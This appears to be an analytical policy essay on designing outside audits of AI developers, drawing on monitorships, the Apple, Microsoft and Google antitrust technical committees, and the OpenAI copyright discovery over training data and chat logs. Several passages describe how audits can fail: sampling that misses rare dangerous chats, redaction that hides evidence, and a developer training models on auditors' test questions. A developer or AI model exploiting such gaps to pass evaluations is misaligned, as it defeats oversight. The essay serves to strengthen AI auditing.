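The decision concerns a court case, not a monitorship, but a monitor has less power than a judge and would probably do no better. Unlike in the Volkswagen dispute, the choice wasn't the company's, so UBS couldn't solve the problem by cooperating more. An AI auditor could face the same obstacle if a developer's correspondence with its national regulator were confidential by law, even if the developer was willing to share it.

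### What the workarounds let a monitor see

Companies and monitors have five main ways of dealing with these laws. The table starts with those that let the monitor see the most.

| Workaround | What the monitor sees | What prosecutors receive |
|---|---|---|
| Local monitor | Potentially the complete files, inside the country | A report, if local law allows the monitor to send it |
| Review on site | Potentially the complete files, but without taking copies away | The monitor's conclusions, without the underlying documents |
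| Consent | Complete information about the people and companies that agree | The same information, if the consent covers them |
| Official channel | Everything, if only the report passes through it; otherwise the documents that officials release | Whatever officials forward |
| Redaction | Only the text that remains | At most the same text |

These methods can be combined, as Alcatel-Lucent did when it used a local monitor and an official channel. This arrangement is much better than redaction for a monitor who has to certify a compliance programme. Redaction lets the company's lawyers decide what the monitor needs to know, whereas here the monitor reads the evidence before anything is removed and can base the conclusion on all of it.

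Lawyers can also redact more than the law requires. In 2026 an Australian judge ordered Credit Suisse to give unredacted documents to insurers, as Insurance Business' *Federal Court orders Credit Suisse to hand insurers unredacted documents* reports. The bank had its reviewers redact anything "connected to, or disclosed in the context of, a client-bank relationship". The judge found that this instruction was at least inaccurate and might go materially beyond Swiss bank secrecy. He had also seen no evidence of whether the bank had asked its customers for consent. A monitor who accepts a redaction without asking what rule the reviewers applied could miss the same mistake.

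Consent works well when a few people control the information, but a company can't easily ask thousands of employees or customers for it. The GDPR also requires that consent be voluntary and lets people withdraw it, and employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. Reviewing files on site avoids these problems in some countries, but in Switzerland an American monitor may need official permission even to do that, because Article 271 applies to what the monitor does on Swiss soil.

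### What these laws could reach in an AI audit

Whether a blocking statute applies depends largely on who receives the information. A private auditor hired by an AI developer isn't a foreign authority, so Article 36 of China's Data Security Law wouldn't by its terms stop a Chinese developer from showing the auditor its files. Other Chinese rules on sending data abroad might. This changes if the auditor has to report to a foreign government. For example, if an American auditor examined the French developer Mistral and reported its training methods to a US regulator, the report would contain the sort of technical information that the French law covers. The Alcatel-Lucent arrangement would then be a useful model.

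The GDPR applies whether the recipient is private or public. Deployment logs are the most obvious problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and colleagues. European regulators treat remote viewing by an outside organisation as a transfer, so the transfer rules apply even if an auditor in San Francisco only views logs stored on a server in Dublin. American firms that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework can receive personal data without a special contract, but membership is open only to organisations under certain US regulators, which excludes many non-profits. Some non-profit AI evaluators would therefore need a special contract or have to work in Europe.

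The developer could remove names from the logs first, but how much this limits the audit depends on what the auditor wants to find out. An auditor who wants to know how often a model helps people write malicious software can count the answers without knowing who asked. To find out whether one person split a dangerous project into 200 innocent-looking requests, the auditor has to be able to link those requests. The developer could preserve the link by replacing each account name with a consistent code. If it deleted every identifier instead, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model had received only harmless questions.

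Training data can include personal information from web pages about millions of people, and a developer couldn't realistically ask them all for consent. An auditor could run searches on the developer's own computers and take away only counts, such as the number of medical records in a sample. Weights are a harder case, since a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A European developer might cite the GDPR to resist even a request for weights, although the argument is much weaker than for logs.

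Auditors will also want staff records. To learn whether a manager overruled the team that tested a model, an auditor might need to read their emails and performance reviews or interview them. Barkow and colleagues warn in their guide that some European countries require the company to consult employee representatives before an interview, and that employees in some countries can refuse to attend. Some employees may also expect to see the interviewer's notes. These steps could delay an audit by weeks if nobody plans for them, so the audit contract should settle them before the work begins.

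### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Unlike the laws above, these controls apply to the technology itself, whoever receives it. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

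The reported terms do not mention auditors, but their effect would depend on the kind of access. A foreign auditor could still get black-box access to a Chinese model by querying its public interface, and white-box access to a model whose weights are already public by downloading them. Sending unreleased weights to an auditor's computers abroad would look much more like an export, and the developer might need a licence for a listed technology.

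It is less clear what would happen if the auditor travelled to China and examined the weights on the developer's computers. The weights would stay in the country, but the auditor might learn restricted technical details and take them home. The final rules would have to settle whether showing technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it. Until they do, a Chinese developer has a plausible legal reason to offer outside auditors only an interface.

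## Apple, Microsoft and Google: antitrust monitors inside technology companies

An AI developer that gives auditors only an interface prevents them from examining the technology itself. In the US antitrust cases against Microsoft and Google, monitors got the right to examine source code. In the Apple case, the monitor could request "any" document, but an appeals court interpreted his task so narrowly that he could make little use of this right.

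Antitrust monitors remain in regular use because Galeotti's May 2025 memorandum covers only the Criminal Division. In *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*, Owen (2026) counted ten civil antitrust settlements in the ten months after the memorandum, six of which allow for a monitor. Owen's firm sells monitoring services, so he has an interest in the trend continuing.

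### Apple: any document, for a narrow purpose

In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had joined a conspiracy with five large publishers to raise the price of e-books. The government first proposed a monitor who would check Apple's compliance with the whole judgment for ten years. Cote (2014), in *Opinion & Order*, explained that she would have preferred no monitor, but that Apple had not shown it was reforming itself. She settled on a two-year monitor who would assess only Apple's antitrust policies and training. She said that checking compliance in general "could be a very expensive and intrusive undertaking".

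The access clause in Cote's injunction was much broader than the monitor's task. On reasonable notice, the monitor could interview "any" Apple personnel, who could bring a lawyer, and could inspect and copy "any" documents. If Apple objected to something the monitor did, it had ten days to tell the government in writing, and could then take the objection to Cote.

On 16 October 2013 Judge Denise Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer the government had nominated, as Apple's monitor. Six days later he met Apple's lawyers, described the documents he wanted and asked to interview directors and senior executives in the week of 18 November. Apple replied that these people were very busy and had not expected to deal with him, and that there was "a lot of anger" in the company about the case.

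Apple objected mainly to timing and scope. The injunction told the monitor to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, so Apple argued that he had nothing to examine until January. Bromwich wanted to use the 90 days to learn how the company already handled antitrust compliance, and he understood from talking to Cote that he should start quickly. His request for existing policies was reasonable, since he needed a baseline, but it is less clear why he needed access to the directors so soon.

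By his sixteenth day, Bromwich was accusing Apple of providing none of the materials it had promised. He then wrote to Apple's chief executive, and later to its board, urging them to deal with him without their outside lawyers. All his earlier monitorships had come from voluntary settlements, and by his account none of those organisations had hired outside lawyers to deal with him. In *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit concluded that he was unprepared for a company that had a monitor forced on it.

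The monitor's fees made matters worse. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15 per cent administrative fee, plus $1,025 an hour for an antitrust specialist, because he was not one. His first two weeks cost $138,432. Apple argued that hourly pay gave him a reason to start early, ask for more and stay longer. Apple paid the fees but the government approved the terms, an arrangement the appeals court called "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". Mediation eventually brought his rate down to $1,000 an hour.

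Apple also challenged Bromwich's independence. When it asked Cote in December 2013 to suspend the monitorship, Bromwich wrote a sworn statement answering its criticisms, and the government filed it with its own papers. Apple said this showed he was taking the government's side, and asked Cote to disqualify him. She refused in January 2014.

### What the appeals court let Apple's monitor demand

On 10 February 2014 the appeals court declined to suspend the monitorship, but only because the government had agreed to a narrow reading of it. Under this reading, Bromwich could assess whether Apple's compliance programmes were appropriate and how the company communicated them to its staff. He could demand documents and interview people only on subjects relevant to that task. He could not investigate whether employees were obeying the antitrust laws.

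Apple's monitor could demand the training slides and the attendance list, and could ask an executive what the course had taught her, but he could not demand her emails with a publisher to find out whether she was fixing prices again. Although the access clause used the word "any", the court limited his access according to the purpose of his job. TD Bank's agreement also ties access to the monitor's mandate, but that mandate includes checking whether the compliance programme reduces the risk of another crime.

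In May 2015 the court upheld Cote's refusal to disqualify Bromwich. It called the joint filing of his statement "the opposite of best practice" but found too little evidence of bias to overrule her. Judge Jesse Furman added that Apple had largely ignored the procedure for objections. Apple complained to Cote about the 90-day period only when it was nearly over. When Cote heard of a problem, she quickly confirmed that employees could have lawyers present and sent the fee dispute to mediation. A ten-day deadline for objections is sensible, but it did little good here because nobody enforced it.

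The monitorship ended in October 2015 without an extension. Bromwich could report on whether Apple's policies and training were well designed, but his mandate did not let him determine whether Apple had stopped colluding. An AI auditor who is allowed to review a developer's safety policy but not to test its models has the same problem. For example, the auditor could approve a rule that every model must pass a hacking test before release without ever learning that the test was too easy.

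### Microsoft: source code and an office on campus

Microsoft's monitors had a wider task and far more technical access. The company settled an antitrust case over its use of Windows to hold back competing software. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) then created a technical committee of three experts in software design and programming. The federal and state plaintiffs jointly chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case* lists the nominees as Harry Saal, Franklin Fite Jr. and Edward Stritter. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before joining, and could not do so for two years after leaving.

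Microsoft had to give the committee a permanent office at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Members could copy any document, enter any building that employees could enter, and interview any employee, who could bring a lawyer. They had a right to reasonable access to any system that employees used, and they could "study, interrogate and interact with the source code", which TD Bank's monitor would have had to argue for.

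In return for access to the code, the members signed Microsoft's standard source-code confidentiality agreement, which the government had to approve first. They could share what they learned only with Microsoft, the government and the court, and could make no public statements about their work. They reported to the government every six months, and immediately if they suspected a violation.

The government could not use the committee's findings as evidence to enforce the judgment, and members could not testify. If the committee found code that broke the rules, it could tell the government where to look. The government could then use its own right to inspect the code and have its own expert testify. This duplicated work, but it also let a Microsoft engineer explain embarrassing code to the committee without the committee's notes being used in court.

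The committee's reports were confidential, so the public record of its findings comes mainly from status reports that the parties filed with the court. Microsoft had to license its communications protocols, the rules that Windows computers follow when they exchange information with Microsoft's servers, so that competitors could build servers that worked with Windows. The committee's largest job turned out to be checking the documentation for these protocols. Its engineers tried to build working software from the documentation and found so many errors and omissions that Microsoft agreed in 2006 to rewrite it.

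The judgment was due to expire in November 2007. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the parties agreed to extend the protocol provisions and the committee's terms to November 2009, with an option for three more years. The judgment expired in May 2011. The committee had access to the source code and the documentation, but it still needed experiments to find gaps in the documentation. A missing step is easy to overlook when reading a 200-page manual, but it becomes apparent when a program built from the manual fails to connect.

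### Google: wider access, over the company's objections

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. His *Final Judgment* (2025), signed on 5 December, restricts Google's distribution deals for six years. It also requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results.

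A five-member technical committee oversees the remedies in the Google search case. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each chose one member. MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) reports that Judge Mehta appointed these three, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, on 21 January. They then chose Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, an executive at Axiom, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

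Most of the access clauses in the Google judgment repeat those in Microsoft's, but the right to examine source code now extends to algorithms. Google had proposed much less access. The opinion accompanying the judgment (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) sets out both sides' drafts next to the final text.

| Subject | Google's proposal | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Non-privileged documents only | Any document |
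| Computer systems | Only as needed to test privacy and security safeguards for user data | Reasonable access to any system that staff can use |
| Source code and algorithms | No right of access | Access under a confidentiality agreement |
| Suspected violations | No duty to report them | Immediate written notice to the government |

Mehta sided with the government on all four. He pointed out that Microsoft's committee had much the same powers. He also quoted an earlier ruling in the Microsoft case that called the committee the "enforcement arm of the government", a less neutral role than the one Morford had in mind for a monitor.

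It is unclear whether Google's committee may read privileged documents. The governments' own right to inspect Google's files is expressly subject to privilege, but the committee's right has no such limit. The committee could argue that this difference gives it access, and Barofsky made a similar argument about the vendor clause in his engagement letter with UBS. The committee's argument would be stronger, because Google asked for the words "non-privileged" and Mehta left them out. But he didn't discuss the point, and another judge might hesitate to infer from silence that a company had lost its privilege. Google also has more reason than UBS to fear waiver, since the committee works closely with the governments that sued Google. Mehta could reduce that risk with a non-waiver order, because the case is still before him.

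The judgment does change the rule on evidence by letting Mehta consider the committee's reports when a government tries to enforce the judgment, although nobody can use them in another case. Members can't be required to testify. This is a useful compromise for AI audits, where a developer may worry less about the regulator reading a report than about a customer using it in a lawsuit. A private contract couldn't fully reproduce it, because the parties can't stop a court from later ordering one of them to produce the report.

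Mehta also addressed the fee problem that had strained Apple's monitorship. If Google objects to an invoice, it must do so within ten days, prove that the expense is unreasonable, and put the disputed money in escrow until the dispute is resolved. The judgment requires Google to pay promptly, and Mehta can penalise it for paying late.

Google can still object in court to any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires. Mehta was wary of becoming "a referee to the minutiae" and doubted the parties' assurance that they would bring him only important disputes.

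### Whether the judgment covers generative AI

The judgment covers generative AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, and it names Google's Gemini app as an example. Google (2025) had called the government's proposals on these products "vastly overbroad". Under the final text, Google may not, for instance, require a phone maker to install Gemini before it can offer the Google Play app store. The committee can therefore demand contracts and data that show how Google distributes Gemini.

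It can't demand Gemini's weights to find out whether the model would help someone build a weapon, because it may only monitor compliance with this judgment, which doesn't address such risks. Bromwich faced a similar limit. An AI auditor who wants to test for dangerous abilities needs a mandate that names them, even if the access clause is broad.

The judgment also separates what the committee may see from what Google must give its competitors. Google must share with competitors some of the user data behind two of its search models, but not its algorithms or the finished language models. This exception doesn't limit the committee's right to see the algorithms. A law could similarly let an AI auditor examine trade secrets that the developer doesn't have to publish.

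### Security terms and the first months

Before the committee could use its right to the code, its members had to sign agreements on services, confidentiality and indemnity, which took until 30 March 2026 to negotiate. Access to source code and algorithms also requires a fourth agreement. Google sent the government its first draft on 14 April, 130 days after the judgment. The agreement was still unsigned on 4 May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The report called it "imperative" to finish the agreement because the committee would need to examine the algorithms behind Google's advertising auctions.

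The committee must also write a security plan for protecting and keeping records of what it collects. The government has to approve the plan, and Google can object to it in court. On 2 April the government forwarded to Google the committee's request for advice on security standards, a list of relevant laws, and an interview with an employee who knew about both. A month later Google had provided none of these, though it said it had identified the right employee.

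Google produced ordinary documents much faster. On 27 April the committee demanded information about Google's existing deals to supply search results and advertisements to other companies, and Google produced documents four days later. Progress on code was slower, but a leak of Google's ranking algorithms could do lasting damage and Mehta had expected the set-up to take a year, so it would be unfair to call the delay obstruction. But an AI auditor with 60 days to test a model before release could lose all of that time to a similar negotiation, so the security terms should be ready before the audit begins.

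In May the parties also argued over how much of competitors' confidential information Google's lawyers could see. Competitors will give the committee business plans and complaints about Google, and Google wanted its lawyers to see everything the committee had considered before making a recommendation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May, Mehta limited the lawyers in most cases to material the committee had relied on, though they can ask for more. He was concerned that competitors would otherwise withhold information. AI auditors may face the same problem when a developer's customers or former employees bring them evidence.

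The committee now has all five members, but the remedies it monitors are only beginning. The government told Mehta that competitors would not begin to receive data and search results before late autumn 2026. Google has appealed the finding that it broke the law, and the government has appealed Mehta's refusal to break up the company. Legal Tech Monitor's *Google, DOJ appeal remedies decision as US judge hires technical committee* (2026) reported that the federal appeals court in Washington had consolidated the appeals by March 2026. If Google wins, the committee could lose its mandate before it has learned much from the code.

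### Reading code and testing weights

Neither judgment mentions model weights. Google's committee could argue that weights are part of an algorithm, or that its right to use the same systems as Google's staff includes the computers that run a model. Google could reply that an algorithm is a procedure and the weights are only the numbers it uses. Even if the committee won, it could learn much less from reading weights than from reading code.

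Code often states a rule in a form that an engineer can read. For example, under the 2002 judgment, Windows could not automatically rearrange icons that a computer maker had placed on the desktop without asking the user, and it could not ask until 14 days after the computer was first switched on. An engineer could check this by finding the code that moves icons and reading the conditions for running it. If no other part of Windows moves icons, the answer applies to every computer with that version. Someone without the code would have to watch a computer for two weeks, and would still know only about that computer.

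Reading code has limits too. A large program has millions of lines, so an engineer may miss the second routine that moves icons. The program's behaviour can also depend on settings that the company changes remotely. The company might sell a different version from the one it showed the engineer, although the engineer can check this by building the program from the code and comparing the result with the product.

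An AI model also has source code, but the code reveals little about what the model will do. It specifies how to combine the user's request with the model's weights to calculate the probability of each possible next piece of text, largely through multiplications and additions repeated over many layers. A model that refuses to help with computer break-ins and a copy fine-tuned to help with them can run on the same code and differ only in their weights.

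In a tiny model, someone could read the behaviour from the weights. For example, a model might refuse whenever 3*a* − 2*b* is greater than zero, where *a* measures how dangerous the request looks and *b* how trustworthy the user seems. Anyone can see that danger makes a refusal more likely and trust makes it less likely. A large model has billions of weights, and the intermediate numbers they produce, called activations, don't come with labels such as "danger" or "trust". Researchers can sometimes work out what an activation represents, but usually by running the model on many inputs and measuring or changing its activations.

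A right to inspect weights is therefore much less useful than a right to experiment with them. An auditor who can only inspect the weights could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the file is the one the developer released. To find out how the model behaves, the auditor has to run it, and may need full white-box access. Researchers have begun to measure how much such access adds to ordinary questioning.

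The phrase "study, interrogate and interact with" is a better starting point for an AI audit than "inspect and copy", because it lets the auditor test the model. But a developer might claim that a chat window is enough for interaction. The agreement would be safer if it listed the permitted experiments and required the developer to supply enough computing power for them, because an auditor without suitable computers could do little with a right to fine-tune.

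Microsoft's campus office also suggests a way to protect the weights. The auditor could work on the developer's premises, using its computers, and leave without a copy. However, the developer could record the auditor's test questions and train the next model to pass them, a problem the Microsoft committee hardly had when it read code. An agreement for on-site testing should therefore bar the developer from keeping the questions or using them in training.

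## The OpenAI copyright litigation: outside inspection of training data and chat logs

In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine its training data in a secure room in San Francisco, after newspapers and authors sued it for training its models on their work. The lawsuits, now consolidated in a federal court in New York, are probably the best-documented case of an AI company being compelled to let outsiders inspect its training data and deployment logs.

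The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. They wanted to know how many of their articles OpenAI had used for training, and how often ChatGPT reproduced them for its users. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, can set aside her orders on them only if they are clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

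### The inspection room

The two sides negotiated the rules for the room, and Wang approved them on 4 October 2024. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) allowed the publishers to send lawyers, consultants and experts cleared for the most confidential material in the case. Each had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to receive their names five business days before their first visit. Visitors showed photo identification and signed a log with their arrival and departure times.

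Inside, they worked on a secured laptop connected to a host computer that held the training data. OpenAI had to give them a guide to the files in advance, and tools good enough to view and search them. If the publishers needed other software, they could request it by supplying a licensed copy and giving seven days' notice, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse. The room was open from 8.30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days, but OpenAI had to make a reasonable effort to let long searches run around the clock.

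Inspectors could not bring in phones, cameras or drives. They took notes on a separate computer and, at the end of each day, copied them onto a drive under OpenAI's supervision. They could record that a search found 40 matches and list the files, but they could not include any of the training data in their notes. To use an excerpt in a court filing, an inspector saved it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to supply a copy or object, and the publishers could challenge an objection in court. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) set similar rules for Microsoft, another defendant.

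OpenAI could watch from outside the room, but only to check that nobody was copying data. It might still have learned what the inspectors were looking for, because the protocol did not expressly forbid it from recording the searches on its own machines, and the inspectors could not encrypt their notes.

### What went wrong in the room

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for obstruction. They described nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They alleged that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and shut down searches in progress. They also told the court that OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one machine in November 2024.

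OpenAI gives a different account of the erasure in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times had requested a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. According to OpenAI, the Times only had to rerun its searches. On either account, the inspectors had to repeat work because they had stored it on a machine they did not control.

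The publishers may not have needed to do most of these searches. In September 2024 OpenAI told Wang that it had no tools to search the training data efficiently, and it proposed the room so that the publishers could search for themselves. In June 2025, after the publishers had spent nine months on negotiations and cross-country trips, OpenAI produced some datasets from Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure how often its models reproduced text they had been trained on. The publishers say that OpenAI had already searched the training data for their articles as part of this project. An AI auditor should therefore begin by asking for a list of the searches and tests the developer has already run.

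### The order to stop deleting chats

The publishers first complained to the court in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting chat logs. On 13 May, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." from then on. The order covered even chats that users had deleted themselves.

The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order would make it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. She refused on 16 May, and Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

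In October 2025 the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data, with some exceptions (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, as the law firm Duane Morris told its clients.

The order reduced users' privacy. If someone deleted a conversation about an illness, OpenAI could have to keep it for a lawsuit that person had nothing to do with. But without the order, evidence could have been lost for good, as Fain's deleted texts nearly were. A developer and an auditor could avoid much of this conflict by agreeing on a fixed retention period before the audit and telling users about it.

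### The demand for 20 million conversations

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost of processing each additional record and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was random but left out business accounts, education accounts, and customers whose own software calls OpenAI's models. The sample would therefore be of little use to an auditor studying how companies' AI agents behave.

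In autumn 2025, OpenAI refused to hand over the whole sample. It offered to search the conversations itself and produce those involving the publishers' work, arguing that the rest came from people with no connection to the case. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called this privacy concern "a pretext".

Wang's order of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why users needed more protection than the case's confidentiality order and the company's own "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs (removing details that identify people). She also cited a California case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, where the judge had directed the AI company Anthropic to produce a complete sample of 5 million records. OpenAI (2025) replied that Anthropic had volunteered those records, so the California judge never had to decide whether a company could filter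 them first. This was a fair point, although OpenAI had relied on the same case when it proposed a sampling method.

Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. National Law Review reports that he found no authority requiring her to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest because they had voluntarily sent their words to OpenAI. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists the safeguards he considered sufficient: the reduction from billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and the confidentiality order.

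Wang had rejected OpenAI's offer to filter the logs because even chats that do not reproduce an article could bear on the company's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. An investigator would also want the whole sample, to calculate how often chats reproduce articles and to check whether the developer's own search missed any.

### What a sample can miss

The sampling method that OpenAI borrowed from the Anthropic case uses Cochran's formula, which gives the number of records needed to estimate a percentage:

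*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Here *p* is the expected share of records with some feature, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If about half of all chats are in English, an investigator needs only 9,604 chats to estimate the share to within one percentage point.

Rare events need far larger samples. Suppose one chat in a million reproduces a long passage from a newspaper. A margin of one percentage point would be useless, so the investigator might aim for a margin of half the true rate, which makes *e* equal to 0.0000005. The formula then gives a sample size of about 15.4 million chats.

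The investigator may see no examples of still rarer events. If users had 20 billion conversations in the period, and ChatGPT gave serious help with a weapon in 1,000 of them, a random sample of 20 million would contain one of these on average, but would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A sample of 120 million would contain six on average, and would have about a 0.25 per cent chance of containing none. The sample of 20 million is large enough to estimate how often ChatGPT copies news, but too small to rule out a rare danger.

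Sampling conversations at random works even worse for catching someone who spreads a project over many chats. If one conversation in 1,000 is sampled, there is less than a 2 per cent chance that the sample will include two or more of a person's 200 suspicious conversations. The auditor would do better to choose accounts at random and read everything in them, but this intrudes much more on the people chosen.

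Deletion can also bias a sample. The publishers allege that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations originally selected, about half of them because it had deleted the originals. In their brief they put the total at over two million, but the replacements they itemise seem to add up to somewhat less: over a million for deletions and 731,402 for a processing error. If the deleted chats were like the others, replacing them would introduce little bias. But suppose that 5 per cent were deleted and that these were ten times as likely to contain copied articles. The true rate would then be 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the rate in the surviving chats, so the sample would understate the copying by 31 per cent.

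Wang had ordered a separate test of whether OpenAI's deletions had destroyed evidence. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, she told OpenAI to draw two random samples from logs it had preserved under the May order, covering one month of American consumers' chats. The publishers' brief describes the results in a redacted passage.

### What de-identification removes

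OpenAI had spent two and a half months de-identifying the 20 million chats by the time Wang ordered it to produce them. The chats it delivered on 15 December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions. OpenAI had used an AI redaction tool and then added further layers of redaction. At a hearing in January, Wang put this at over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable".

OpenAI produced a less redacted version on 22 January 2026. The publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles. A tool that removes people's names can easily remove a reporter's byline too, because it removes names whether or not they matter to the investigation.

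This kind of error makes the sampling problem worse. In the weapons example, a sample of 120 million should contain six of the dangerous chats. If the redactions hide the telltale words in half of them, an investigator can expect to recognise only three, and the chance of recognising none rises from 0.25 per cent to 5 per cent. An auditor could measure this effect by planting invented chats in the data before the developer redacts it, then checking how many a search still finds.

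With lighter redaction, people can still be recognisable from what they write, even without their names. A patient might mention a rare disease, a small town and a recent divorce in one conversation. OpenAI therefore also restricted how the publishers could copy and print the logs. For an audit, the developer could heavily redact the whole sample and let a few cleared people see the original text of the chats that look important.

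### Another 88 million logs

In January 2026 the publishers' lawyers questioned Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify for it about the logs, and learned more about Project Giraffe. Three days later they asked for the project's collections of ChatGPT conversations. On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two of them, with 78 million and 10 million logs, and to discuss with the publishers how to protect users' privacy. In the order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), Wang also found that Monaco had not been properly prepared and that OpenAI's objections had frustrated the questioning. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models reproducing protected text.

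The publishers questioned Monaco again in April. According to their motion, he testified that OpenAI had assembled and de-identified the 78 million chats by June 2023, before the Times sued. In August 2025, he had sworn that 20 million records was far more than he had ever de-identified with a particular tool. Both statements could be literally true if OpenAI used a different tool for the larger set, but the August statement would still have given the court a very misleading idea of what the company could do.

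In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million chats had been in the inspection room's data since April 2025. If so, the inspectors had access to the logs for about a year without knowing what they were. An index of each dataset's contents and purpose would probably have helped them more than better search software.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20-million sample and to treat it as proved that ChatGPT substantially and systematically reproduces their work. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a ruling on the motion. The main question of fair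 use was still undecided in early November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The publishers also asked for any similar evaluations that OpenAI ran after they sued, or at least a privilege log listing them. Wang refused for the time being, so it remains unsettled whether tests that a developer runs during a lawsuit are ordinary company records or protected legal work.

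### The deleted book datasets

The authors suing OpenAI also had a dispute with it over its communications with its lawyers. According to Stein (2026), *Opinion & Order*, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted them in mid-2022. The authors wanted to know why OpenAI deleted them. If it did so because it thought that copying the books was illegal, this could help prove wilful infringement, which raises the maximum damages to $150,000 per work.

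In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025 one of its in-house lawyers testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI refused to let him answer further questions about it. In June it replaced its earlier statements about non-use with versions that left the reason out. In July it told the authors that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

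On 24 November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the deletion or about Library Genesis. She thought the company had disclosed a privileged reason for the deletion, kept changing its position on what was privileged, and put its good faith at issue by denying wilful infringement.

Stein set her ruling aside on 6 February 2026. He found that the words "due to non-use" did not reveal legal advice, so using them did not waive the privilege. He criticised OpenAI's "inartful" wording and its improper refusal to let the witness answer a question about non-privileged facts, but did not think either justified removing the privilege. He also held that denying an accusation of wilfulness is different from claiming to have acted in good faith. A company that tells a jury it believed its conduct was lawful may have to disclose its lawyers' advice, but OpenAI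 had promised not to make that argument.

Both judges agreed that the exception for communications made to further a crime or fraud did not apply. Wang, who had read a sample of the documents in private, reasoned that any discussion of deleting the books must have come after the alleged crime of downloading them.

OpenAI kept its lawyers' communications secret, but it can't defend itself with evidence that its staff thought they were acting legally. It also recovered versions of the datasets and gave them to the authors suing it, who consider them incomplete. The authors can examine these versions and know who took part in the decision, but they still don't have a full explanation of it.

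An audit contract could include a similar trade-off. If a developer withholds its lawyers' assessment of a dangerous test result, perhaps for fear that showing it to an auditor would waive privilege, the developer should not be able to cite that assessment as evidence that the model is safe. The contract could also require engineers to record what they delete, when, and for what operational reason. The developer would find it hard to present such a routine record as legal advice.

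### How an auditor differs from a litigant

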